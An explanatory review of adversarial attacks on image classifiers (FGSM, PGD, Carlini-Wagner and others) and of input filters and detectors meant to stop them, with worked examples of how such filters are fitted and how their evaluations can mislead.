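# Limits of input filters as a defence against adversarial examples

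## Adversarial examples, backdoors and input filters

An input filter cleans each input to a trained machine-learning model or decides whether to let it through. Engineers build these filters mainly to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them but a person would not. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "7" or "stop sign". Slight edits to a malicious file can also get it past a malware-detection model.

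People have tried to fool learned classifiers since at least the early 2000s, when the targets were spam filters. Image models became the main testing ground after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for small changes to an image that would raise a deep network's error, and found that a barely perceptible change could alter the label the network assigned. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

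### What counts as an adversarial example

Let C be the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and x′ the altered input. Then x′ is an adversarial example if C(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give x′ a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

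Researchers measure the distance in three main ways. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, which can stay small even when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. None of them matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner point out, so a budget is only a proxy for "a person would not be fooled".

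Budgets also depend on the pixel scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in some papers and from 0 to 255 in others, so a budget of 8 in one paper is 8/255, or about 0.03, in another. Three image collections recur: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (more than 14 million photographs). In *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020) built a detector out of ordinary image operations and used the customary budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

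### One gradient-sign step

To find a damaging change, an attacker can borrow the machinery of training. Training a network involves computing a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and then the gradient of that loss, which measures how fast it would rise or fall with each of the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step:

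x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy model for four-pixel pictures multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "7" if the total is above zero and "3" otherwise. In this example, the picture is a 7 and ε is 0.1. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the total, so they decrease the pixels with positive weights and increase the pixels with negative weights.

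| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Step | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Altered x′ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The total falls from 0.3 to −0.5 and the answer changes to "3". The drop of 0.8 equals ε times the summed size of the weights (0.1 × 8), so it tends to grow with the number of pixels. If the weights for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit also had an average size of 2, a step of only 0.001 per pixel would shift the total by 0.001 × 2 × 784, or about 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because tiny changes add up in this way.

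No other change within the L∞ budget does more damage to a linear model like this one. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the step to a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. People can still read the digits after a change of that size, because each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink. In a deep network the step only approximates the most damaging change, yet one such network still misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images altered with the same budget.

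### The named attacks

The single step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and is the simplest gradient-based attack. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small FGSM steps and clips the pixels back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can rerun it from others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been a standard test since.

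The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) also uses gradients but changes few pixels. It ranks pixels by how far a change to each would push the output towards the target label, then alters the highest-ranked ones until the label changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), where it succeeded in 97% of attempts on MNIST while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average.

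Optimisation-based attacks search for the smallest change that makes a network mislabel an image. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between labels as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty, which falls to zero once the model gives the target label, and it searches for the smallest constant that still succeeds. It was first used against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried, so the 0.5% figure had depended on the attacks available at the time.

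Query-based attacks need only the model's answers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts with an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image until it reaches the boundary between labels. It then submits many slightly different copies, works out from the returned labels which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and moves towards the original again.

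The groups overlap, since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also compute gradients. But FGSM, BIM and PGD work within a fixed budget and tend to spread noise over the whole picture, while the optimisation-based attacks keep the change as small as they can. A filter fitted to FGSM noise may miss a change that is a fifth of the size or that affects 4% of the pixels.

### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

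All seven attacks happen at test time, when the model is already trained and the attacker alters only its input. In an attack during training, the attacker changes the model itself by tampering with the training data or the training process.

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It stays dormant until an input contains the attacker's trigger, which can be a pattern, an object, a phrase or an image effect. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker, which it labels as speed limit signs. At test time the attacker only has to put the sticker on a stop sign, which requires no computation. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to develop ways of finding models with backdoors.

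Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its structure and weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker has only the outputs. Chen and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based ones, which use the probability the model assigns to each label, and decision-based ones such as HopSkipJump, which use only the final label. These attacks require querying the model, and an online service can limit how many queries it answers. Google's image-recognition service, for example, allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote.

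Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and use the resulting examples against the target. Kurakin and colleagues used printed pictures to fool a phone's image-recognition app without access to its model.

An attacker may have every weight of a model but not know that a filter processes its inputs first, and a paper can still describe the attack as white-box. Surviving such an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and aims at the model and defence together.

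### Purifiers and detectors

According to Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a defender who controls only the inputs to a deployed model can correct a malicious input or reject it. A purifier corrects inputs by changing x to g(x) before it reaches the model C, so the user receives the label C(g(x)). A detector rejects inputs it labels adversarial and passes the rest to the model unaltered.

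A purifier processes clean images as well as attacked ones, so it can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and on its own it doesn't show that an attack has taken place. A detector can raise an alarm, which Gupta and colleagues consider essential for security, but the user gets no answer for any input it rejects, including clean ones rejected by mistake. The same image operations can serve both purposes. Gupta and colleagues apply a sequence of them to each image and use the difference between the original and processed versions to judge whether someone has tampered with it.

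The simplest purifiers are everyday image operations. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. A median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. Reducing the number of colour levels rounds away small changes, though not all of them. For example, if pixels run from 0 to 255 and the filter rounds each to the nearest multiple of 32, an attacker who adds 8 to a pixel at 100 has no effect, because 100 and 108 both round to 96. But a pixel at 110 rounds to 96, while the altered value of 118 rounds to 128, so the filter turns a change of 8 into a change of 32. This happens to about a quarter of pixels.

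To measure how often such processing undoes an attack, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after a transformation. They used it to study printing an image and photographing the print, which is in effect an unintended purifier. A large fraction of their adversarial images still fooled the model afterwards.

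People want filters because they don't require changing the model. The main alternative is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This can work, but it can also lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, while Gupta and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 95% to 87% on the same dataset after such training. In their example of cars that recognise road signs, adversarial training requires retraining the model, evaluating it again and installing it in every car each time a new attack is discovered, whereas a filter might need only new thresholds. A filter can also protect a model that its owner bought and cannot inspect. However, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that image preprocessing is seen as obsolete because adaptive attacks bypass it easily.

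### Measuring a filter's mistakes

A detector's recall is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags.

The table shows how a hypothetical detector performs on two sets of 1,000 images. In both sets, it catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the clean images.

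| | Half the images adversarial | 1% adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Adversarial but passed | 50 | 1 |
| Clean but flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Clean and passed | 450 | 891 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its F1 score drops from 0.90 to 0.15 because clean images cause nearly all the alarms in the right-hand column. Gupta and colleagues tested on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so their F1 scores correspond to the left-hand column. A reader who expects attacks to be rare also needs the false-positive rate.

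The useful figures for a purifier are the model's accuracy on clean inputs after filtering, its accuracy on attacked inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted.

### What to ask before trusting a filter

1. How did the builders fit the filter, and did they need attack samples, meaning adversarial inputs that they made in advance?
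2. Does it still work on attacks that they left out?
3. Does it hold up against an attacker who knows exactly what it does?
4. If one filter fails that test, does a set of filters do better, or one picked at random for each input?
5. Can a filter fitted only on clean data do without attack samples, and does it come with any mathematical guarantee?
6. Does the filter do anything about a backdoor that is already in the model?
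7. If it does not, would a filter designed for triggers do better, and which triggers would still get through?

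## Building a filter, and where it needs attack samples

Some attack samples take a long time to make. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) timed their attacks on a desktop computer. On CIFAR-10, FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, but a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible took 367 seconds, so 250 samples would take more than a day. The main problem, though, is that defenders can only make samples of attacks they know about, and a filter fitted to those may miss others.

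Some filters need attack samples while running, because they compare each new input with stored examples. Others need them earlier, when the builder chooses settings such as a threshold, the weights of a network or the order of several image operations. Every filter needs them for testing, because without a mathematical guarantee there is no other way to measure how many attacks it stops. So when researchers claim that their filter needs no attack samples, they can only mean for running it or choosing its settings.

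### Fixed transformations

The simplest filters are image operations with settings that the builder fixes in advance. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five of them on attacked ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a picture of 224 × 224, enlarges each crop and averages the model's predictions.
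- Bit-depth reduction leaves 3 bits per colour channel, which gives eight levels.
- JPEG compression runs at a quality of 75 out of 100.
- Total variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and fills in the smoothest picture that roughly fits the rest.
- Image quilting replaces each patch of 5 × 5 pixels with a close match from a library of a million patches, which come from clean training images.

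Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of pixels valued 100, 100, 108 and 100 has a total variation of 0 + 8 + 8 = 16, and changing the 108 back to 100 reduces it to zero. Small perturbations add a lot of variation, so the smoothest picture tends to leave them out. Quilting leaves none of the attacker's pixels in the output, although they still influence which patches the filter picks.

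None of the five filters needs attack samples to run, and only quilting needs stored images. Guo and colleagues used the same settings against all four of their attacks (FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner). The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the filter. Without a filter, the attacks nearly always succeeded. The model correctly labelled 40–60% of attacked images with cropping, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. It correctly labelled 76% of clean images without a filter. The filters did better when Guo and colleagues also trained the network on transformed images, but this requires the defender to change the model, which filters are supposed to avoid.

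Builders still have to get the settings from somewhere, and clean images can be a poor guide. Xu and colleagues reduced the colours of CIFAR-10 images to either 5 bits or 4 bits per channel:

| | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images from one Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.84% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 94.55% | 40% |
| 4 bits | 93.11% | 84% |

Someone with only clean images would choose 5 bits because it reduces accuracy less than 4 bits does. They couldn't know that 4 bits restores the correct label for twice as many attacked images.

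### Thresholds set on clean data

Xu and colleagues used operations like these to build a detector. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the model on the original input and again on a simplified copy, then compares the two sets of probabilities:

score = ‖p(x) − p(squeezed x)‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute differences across all labels. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the model is completely sure of a different label each time. Squeezing a clean image should hardly affect the prediction, but squeezing an attacked one may undo the perturbation and bring back the correct label. Here is a made-up example with three labels:

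| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Clean cat, squeezed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Attacked cat, original | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | |
| Attacked cat, squeezed | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.52 |

The threshold that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so their detector would pass the first cat and reject the second.

The final detectors combine two or three squeezers and use the highest score, because different squeezers work best against different attacks. On MNIST, reducing the image to black and white detected at least 97.9% of the examples from every attack that limits L∞ or L2 distance, but only 56% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels. A median blur over 3 × 3 pixels detected at least 89% of the examples from that Carlini-Wagner attack.

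Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. This gave 0.0029 for MNIST and 1.21 for ImageNet. The MNIST value is tiny because squeezing a clean digit barely changes the prediction. Setting the threshold this way controls the false-positive rate regardless of the attack, but recall still depends on the attack. On images not used to set the thresholds, the false-positive rates were 4.0% for MNIST, 4.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.3% for ImageNet.

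A companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes a different rule, which sets the threshold at the value that gives the highest accuracy on a training set drawn from 6,000 clean and 6,000 adversarial images. This rule needs attack samples. Xu and colleagues rejected it because most real inputs are harmless, while half of a balanced set is adversarial.

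However, they used attack samples to decide which squeezers to combine. For each dataset, they tried several combinations and reported the one that detected the most adversarial examples across all their attacks. The detection rates of 98% for MNIST, 85% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for ImageNet are therefore the best of several attempts. They could not have made this choice using only clean images. On ImageNet, for instance, 3-bit colour did better than 5-bit colour when each was used alone (75% against 61%), but the best combination included the 5-bit version.

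The gains from combining squeezers were also small. On CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 median blur alone caught 83.6% of successful attacks, and the best combination of three squeezers caught 84.5%. Xu and colleagues give the example of one Carlini-Wagner attack on which combining raised the detection rate from 97.87% to 100%, but that is a rise from 46 to 47 out of 47 images. No combination reliably detected FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the same three squeezers caught only 21% of successful examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations survive squeezing.

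MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, also relies on clean data, but it learns its transformation instead of using a ready-made one. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, gives the example of compressing the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 10 or 50 numbers. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that the default version is trained to minimise the average squared difference between the training images and their reconstructions. The autoencoder learns to rebuild images like those accurately, but it is less accurate on unusual ones.

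MagNet rejects an input if an autoencoder's reconstruction of it differs from the original by more than a threshold chosen on a validation set. Another detector compares the model's predictions for the input and the reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. These detectors are meant to catch large perturbations. If an input passes, an autoencoder rebuilds it to remove any small perturbation before the model labels it.

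Meng and Chen argue in *MagNet* (2017) that a defence should not depend on how attackers generate their examples, and that learning without adversarial examples helps it generalise. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods after adjusting feature squeezing to match MagNet's false-positive rates:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of both | 0.40% | 1.28% |
| Successful attacks MagNet detected | 95.6% | 50.5% |
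| Successful attacks feature squeezing detected | 78.8% | 61.9% |

MagNet did very well on digits but missed half the attacks on colour pictures, probably because this type of detector depends on how well it models normal images, and small photographs vary far more than digits do. Purifiers built on diffusion models also learn from clean images, but try to fix this problem with a much better generator. In the same comparison, feature squeezing's detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms were tolerated. On CIFAR-10, it detected 84.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.9%, but only 61.9% with a rate of 1.28%.

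### Detectors and denoisers trained on attacks

Another approach is to train a network on both clean and adversarial examples to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues describe a detector by Metzen and colleagues (2017), who attached a small network to a middle layer of a classifier. They trained only the small network and froze the classifier's weights, so the classifier's accuracy on clean images did not change. Their detector is not strictly an input filter, because it needs access to the classifier's internal signals. Grosse and colleagues instead added an "adversarial" label to the classifier and retrained it, which reduced its accuracy on clean images.

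Detectors of this kind need attack samples to train the network's weights. Xu and colleagues object that these detectors require many samples and tend to overfit to the attacks that produced those samples. According to *Design of secure and robust cognitive system for malware detection* (2022), such a detector performs well if the training and test attacks come from the same process and the perturbation is large enough.

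Under those conditions the results can be nearly perfect. Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, trained several standard classifiers to separate 30,000 clean MNIST images from 30,000 adversarial ones, 10,000 each from FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 97.0% of the time using the raw pixels. They then applied 14 image operations to each picture, subtracted the result from the original, and trained on brightness and noise statistics of the difference. The random forest's accuracy rose to 99.9%, and that of logistic regression, a much simpler method, rose from 79.0% to 99.7%. With informative measurements and 30,000 labelled attacks, the choice of learning method made little difference, except that a support vector machine reached only 75%.

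A purifier can also train on attacks. APE-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks.) The first network learns to turn both clean and attacked images into images that resemble clean data. Carlini and Wagner's *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) compares it to MagNet's purifier. The two have the same goal, but MagNet's autoencoder needs no attacked images for training.

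In the doctoral dissertation *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks*, Gupta (2021) considered using a trained classifier to detect attacks. On 5,000 adversarial and 500 clean MNIST images, a random forest and a decision tree each reached 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for Gupta's own method, a genetic search for filter sequences. With that mix of images, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 91%. Gupta preferred the genetic search partly because a trained classifier's accuracy depends on the adversarial dataset, but the search also depends on one.

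### Searching for a sequence of filters

Gupta and colleagues developed the original version of this search in 2020, after noticing that different operations expose different attacks. For example, FGSM scatters noise that does not follow the edges of objects, so edge-preserving smoothing removes a lot of it. Smoothing therefore changes an attacked image more than a clean one. A sequence of operations might increase this difference, but it is hard to guess which sequence.

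A genetic algorithm looks for good solutions by imitating natural selection. It starts with a population of random candidates, keeps the best, combines them to produce new ones, and makes occasional random changes. Gupta and colleagues represent each candidate as a string of bits, with three bits per operation for colour images:

| Code | Operation | Code | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Do nothing | 100 | Thin the lines |
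| 001 | Adaptive smoothing | 101 | Pixellate |
| 010 | Bilateral smoothing | 110 | Blur |
| 011 | Add noise | 111 | Sharpen |

Both types of smoothing preserve edges. The string 111000011001100 therefore means sharpen, do nothing, add noise, apply adaptive smoothing, and thin the lines.

The algorithm needs one set of adversarial images and one set of clean images. It proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a population of bit strings.
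2. Apply each candidate sequence to every image in both sets.
3. Subtract each processed image from its original to get a difference image, and summarise that as a single number, the histogram average.
4. Average these numbers over the adversarial set to get H_a, and over the clean set to get H_c.
5. Give the candidate a fitness of (H_a − H_c)².
6. Rank the candidates, discard the worse half, and create replacements by crossing the survivors.
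7. Flip bits at random with a probability of 0.05, then repeat from step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the candidate at the top of the ranking is the filter sequence.

Gupta and colleagues define the histogram average as the average height of the image's histogram, a chart of how many pixels have each brightness. Taken literally, this equals the number of pixels divided by the number of bars, so it is the same for all images of the same size. Anyone rebuilding the method will need a measure that varies between images, such as the average brightness of the difference image.

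Crossing swaps a stretch of bits between two parents. Suppose the string above swaps its fourth to ninth bits with those of 010110101010001. One of the children is 111110101001100, which means sharpen, blur, pixellate, apply adaptive smoothing, and thin the lines. If a mutation then flips the last bit, the final step becomes pixellation instead of thinning.

The full method adds four other measures to the squared difference. These are the Euclidean distance between the adversarial and clean histograms, the cross-entropy between them (a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another), the same cross-entropy after fitting a bell curve to each histogram, and a loss function. The algorithm weights each measure by its size relative to the sum of the others, so the largest measure counts the most.

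In one run on MNIST, with FGSM as the attack, the best fitness rose from 61.65 to 89.46 over 20 rounds. Each operation has a two-bit code for MNIST, and the winning string, 111100, meant adding noise twice and then doing nothing. The resulting detector flagged images based on distance checks, including a histogram average between 100 and 114. Its F1 score was 0.98 on 500 FGSM images and 500 clean ones. There are only 64 six-bit strings, so a builder could try them all for MNIST. Four steps with three-bit codes give 4,096 strings, and each further step multiplies the number by eight, so the search becomes more useful with more operations and longer sequences.

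Gupta and colleagues generated at least 250 samples for each attack. They used 75% for the search and kept 25% for testing, with an equal number of clean images in each case. They also threw some samples away, either because the perturbation exceeded the budget or because the attack stopped working once the image had been through rounding and saving. The search found different sequences for different attacks:

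| Attack | Sequence for MNIST | F1 | Sequence for CIFAR-10 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Greyscale, noise twice | 0.94 | Sharpen twice, blur, adaptive smoothing | 0.92 |
| JSMA | Greyscale, noise three times | 0.99 | Greyscale, sharpen, adaptive smoothing, sharpen | 0.95 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Adaptive smoothing, bilateral smoothing, noise | 0.92 | Greyscale, sharpen twice, noise, blur | 0.94 |
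| DeepFool | Noise twice, adaptive smoothing | 0.96 | Greyscale, blur twice, sharpen, noise | 0.95 |

Separate runs could also produce different winning sequences. The JSMA sequence for MNIST won in 80% of runs, but the DeepFool sequence for CIFAR-10 won in only 20%.

It may seem odd to defend a model by adding noise to images, but the sequence only serves to measure the input.

Without the adversarial set, there is no H_a and so no fitness. The four additional measures also compare adversarial images with clean ones, so they cannot fill the gap. The following made-up numbers show why clean images are not enough:

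| Sequence | H_c | H_a for attack A | Fitness for A | H_a for attack B | Fitness for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, sharpen | 40 | 52 | 144 | 41 | 1 |
| Noise, noise | 70 | 72 | 4 | 79 | 81 |

The clean averages, 40 and 70, are no basis for choosing between the two sequences. The first looks much better under attack A, and the second looks much better under attack B. The desktop program that Gupta and colleagues built around their algorithm therefore asks the user for a folder of adversarial images as well as a folder of clean ones.

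The finished filter also uses some of this information when it runs. One of its checks compares the histogram of a new difference image with stored histograms from the adversarial and clean sets to see which is closer. Gupta and colleagues describe their approach as independent of the type of attack, but adapting it to a new attack requires samples of that attack. In their road-sign example, the car manufacturer would need them to work out the new thresholds.

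### Dual filtering and its cold start

Two years later, Dasgupta and Gupta made a stronger claim. They state in their abstract that their dual-filtering strategy "does not require adversarial sample generation". It places filters in front of the model, as before, and adds outlier detectors after it. These learn what clean inputs with a given label look like and flag anything that does not fit. The system handles each input like this:

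1. A filter sequence, picked at random from a library, processes the input and measures how much it changed.
2. If the measurement crosses a threshold, the system puts the input in its adversarial dataset and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model labels the original input, and an outlier detector for that label examines it.
4. If it is an outlier, it goes into the adversarial dataset. If not, the user receives the label and the input goes into the clean dataset.
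5. The clean dataset retrains the outlier detectors. Once the adversarial dataset is large enough, a genetic search uses it to find better filter sequences.

The outlier detectors do not need adversarial examples for training. One of the main ones uses negative selection, an idea borrowed from the immune system. The algorithm places detectors at random in the space of possible inputs and deletes any that match clean examples. The system treats any later input that matches a remaining detector as an outlier.

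The filter search needs attack samples. It now aims for accuracy, speed and a varied mix of filters, and it measures accuracy by the F1 score, which cannot be calculated without knowing which inputs are adversarial. If the adversarial dataset is empty, the recall used in that score is zero divided by zero. Clean images alone are enough to set each filter's normal range, which runs from the lowest to the highest value the filter gives for them, plus a small margin. Feature squeezing also uses clean images to set its threshold and attack samples to choose its operations.

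So the defender doesn't have to generate samples for the search, but has to wait for attackers to send some. The outlier detectors must recognise these without help from the filters, and any input they misclassify goes into the wrong dataset. If 1% of inputs were adversarial and the detectors had the error rates of the hypothetical detector described earlier, 92% of the adversarial dataset would be clean images, and collecting 250 real attacks would take nearly 28,000 inputs. Attacks that the detectors miss end up in the clean dataset, and training on them makes the detectors accept similar ones. Dasgupta and Gupta try to limit this by running a statistical test on recent inputs and discarding them if their distribution looks different from the overall one.

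Gupta's dissertation describes the same design and its "cold start problem". Both datasets are empty at the beginning, so neither kind of inspection works until enough samples have arrived. The system also has to assume that the first inputs are clean, because the outlier detectors learn from bad data if an attacker sends some of them. On MNIST, two of the outlier methods needed about 250 random samples per class, or 2,500 for the ten digits. At the same rate, the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet test would require 250,000. Gupta avoided the problem in some experiments by loading 1,000 clean images per class in advance. This is a reasonable solution for a defender who has the training data, but it leaves the adversarial dataset empty.

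Dasgupta and Gupta generated their own attack samples, 100,000 with each of FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They also compared 19 outlier methods against FGSM on the digit 0, and accuracy ranged from 26% to 99%. In another comparison, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean examples, scored 0.99 against FGSM but 0.42 against Carlini-Wagner. Negative selection scored 0.93 against FGSM and 0.96 against Carlini-Wagner. A builder could train either detector with only clean images, but would need attack samples to choose between them.

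Dasgupta has continued this work with Roy in *A Robust Framework for Adaptive Selection of Filter Ensembles* (Roy and Dasgupta, 2022), which trains a framework to model clean data and recognise corrupted inputs by how they differ from it. An optimisation procedure then selects varied filter sequences that each have fair detection accuracy. Measuring this accuracy again requires inputs known to be corrupted. A later version, *Defending Learning Systems Against Mean-Shift Perturbations* (Roy and Dasgupta, 2024), selects filters to protect a model against known attacks, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and an attack on the training data.

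### Choosing and testing with the same samples

Before any testing, the filters differ in what they need:

| Filter | Needed to run it | Needed to choose its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | Nothing, except clean patches for quilting | Nothing, if the builder does not compare settings |
| Feature squeezing | Nothing | Clean images for the threshold, attack samples for the combination |
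| MagNet | Nothing | Clean images |
| Trained detectors, APE-GAN | Nothing | Clean images and attack samples |
| Genetic search | Stored histograms from clean and attacked images | Clean images and attack samples |
| Dual filtering | A growing store of clean inputs and suspected attacks | Clean images for the outlier detectors, attacks for the filter search |

Samples for choosing settings are easy to confuse with samples for testing. Gupta writes in the dissertation that "we generate attack samples for our testing purposes", and then that the genetic algorithm uses these samples to search for filters. They are then no longer a fair test, because the search picked the filter sequence that performed best on them.

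Gupta found that when the search aimed only for accuracy, the winning sequences had an F1 score of 99% on MNIST during the search but 87% afterwards on a random set of clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 90% to 72%. When sequences also had to include different families of filters, the score fell from 97% to 93% on MNIST and from 88% to 83% on CIFAR-10. Choosing by search score alone would therefore have picked the sequences that did worse on the later test for both datasets.

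Holding back some samples, as Gupta and colleagues did in 2020, avoids this type of error, but a quarter of 250 images is only about 62. If a filter catches 59 of them, or 95%, its true detection rate for that attack could plausibly be between 87% and 98%. That range is too wide to separate most of the sequences in their results. More samples would narrow it, but samples from one attack can't show how the filter would handle a different one.

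## Testing the filter on attacks it was not built for

To find out how a filter handles a different attack, its builder has to leave some attacks out of the fitting on purpose. A held-out-attack test works like this:

1. Choose several attack methods and set one or more aside.
2. Fit the filter, including its thresholds, with clean images and samples of the other attacks.
3. Freeze all the settings.
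4. Measure recall on each held-out attack separately, and the false-positive rate on new clean images.
5. Repeat with other attacks set aside.

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) trained a detector on a mixture of six attacks, and it scored at least 99.75% accuracy on each of them. They warn that this does not measure generalisation to unseen attacks, because the training set included samples of all six.

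### A filter fitted to FGSM

Gupta and colleagues took the sequences that their genetic search had found with FGSM samples and tried them on other attacks. These are the F1 scores:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (used for fitting) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| BIM | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.70 | Not tested |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.56 |
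| DeepFool | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.36 | 0.28 |

A score of 0.70 is only slightly better than a detector would get by flagging every image, because half the test images were adversarial. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. The scores for HopSkipJump and JSMA on MNIST are barely higher. The scores for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are much lower, and fall below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin for each image.

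*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on ImageNet. One of them, which measures how far the model's internal signals are from their usual values for clean images, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 against all six attacks, so it was flagging practically every image. Its F1 score of 0.66 was still higher than feature squeezing's on three of the six attacks.

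A detector with an F1 score below 0.67 may still be useful, because the few alarms it raises may be correct. On a balanced test, F1 equals 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The FGSM score of 0.98 on MNIST is only possible if f is about 4% or less. If f was the same for the other attacks, the filter caught about 54% of JSMA images, 26% of DeepFool images and 22% of Carlini-Wagner images. Someone who had tested the filter only on FGSM would have expected it to miss at most 4% of attacks, but by this estimate it missed more than three-quarters of the Carlini-Wagner images.

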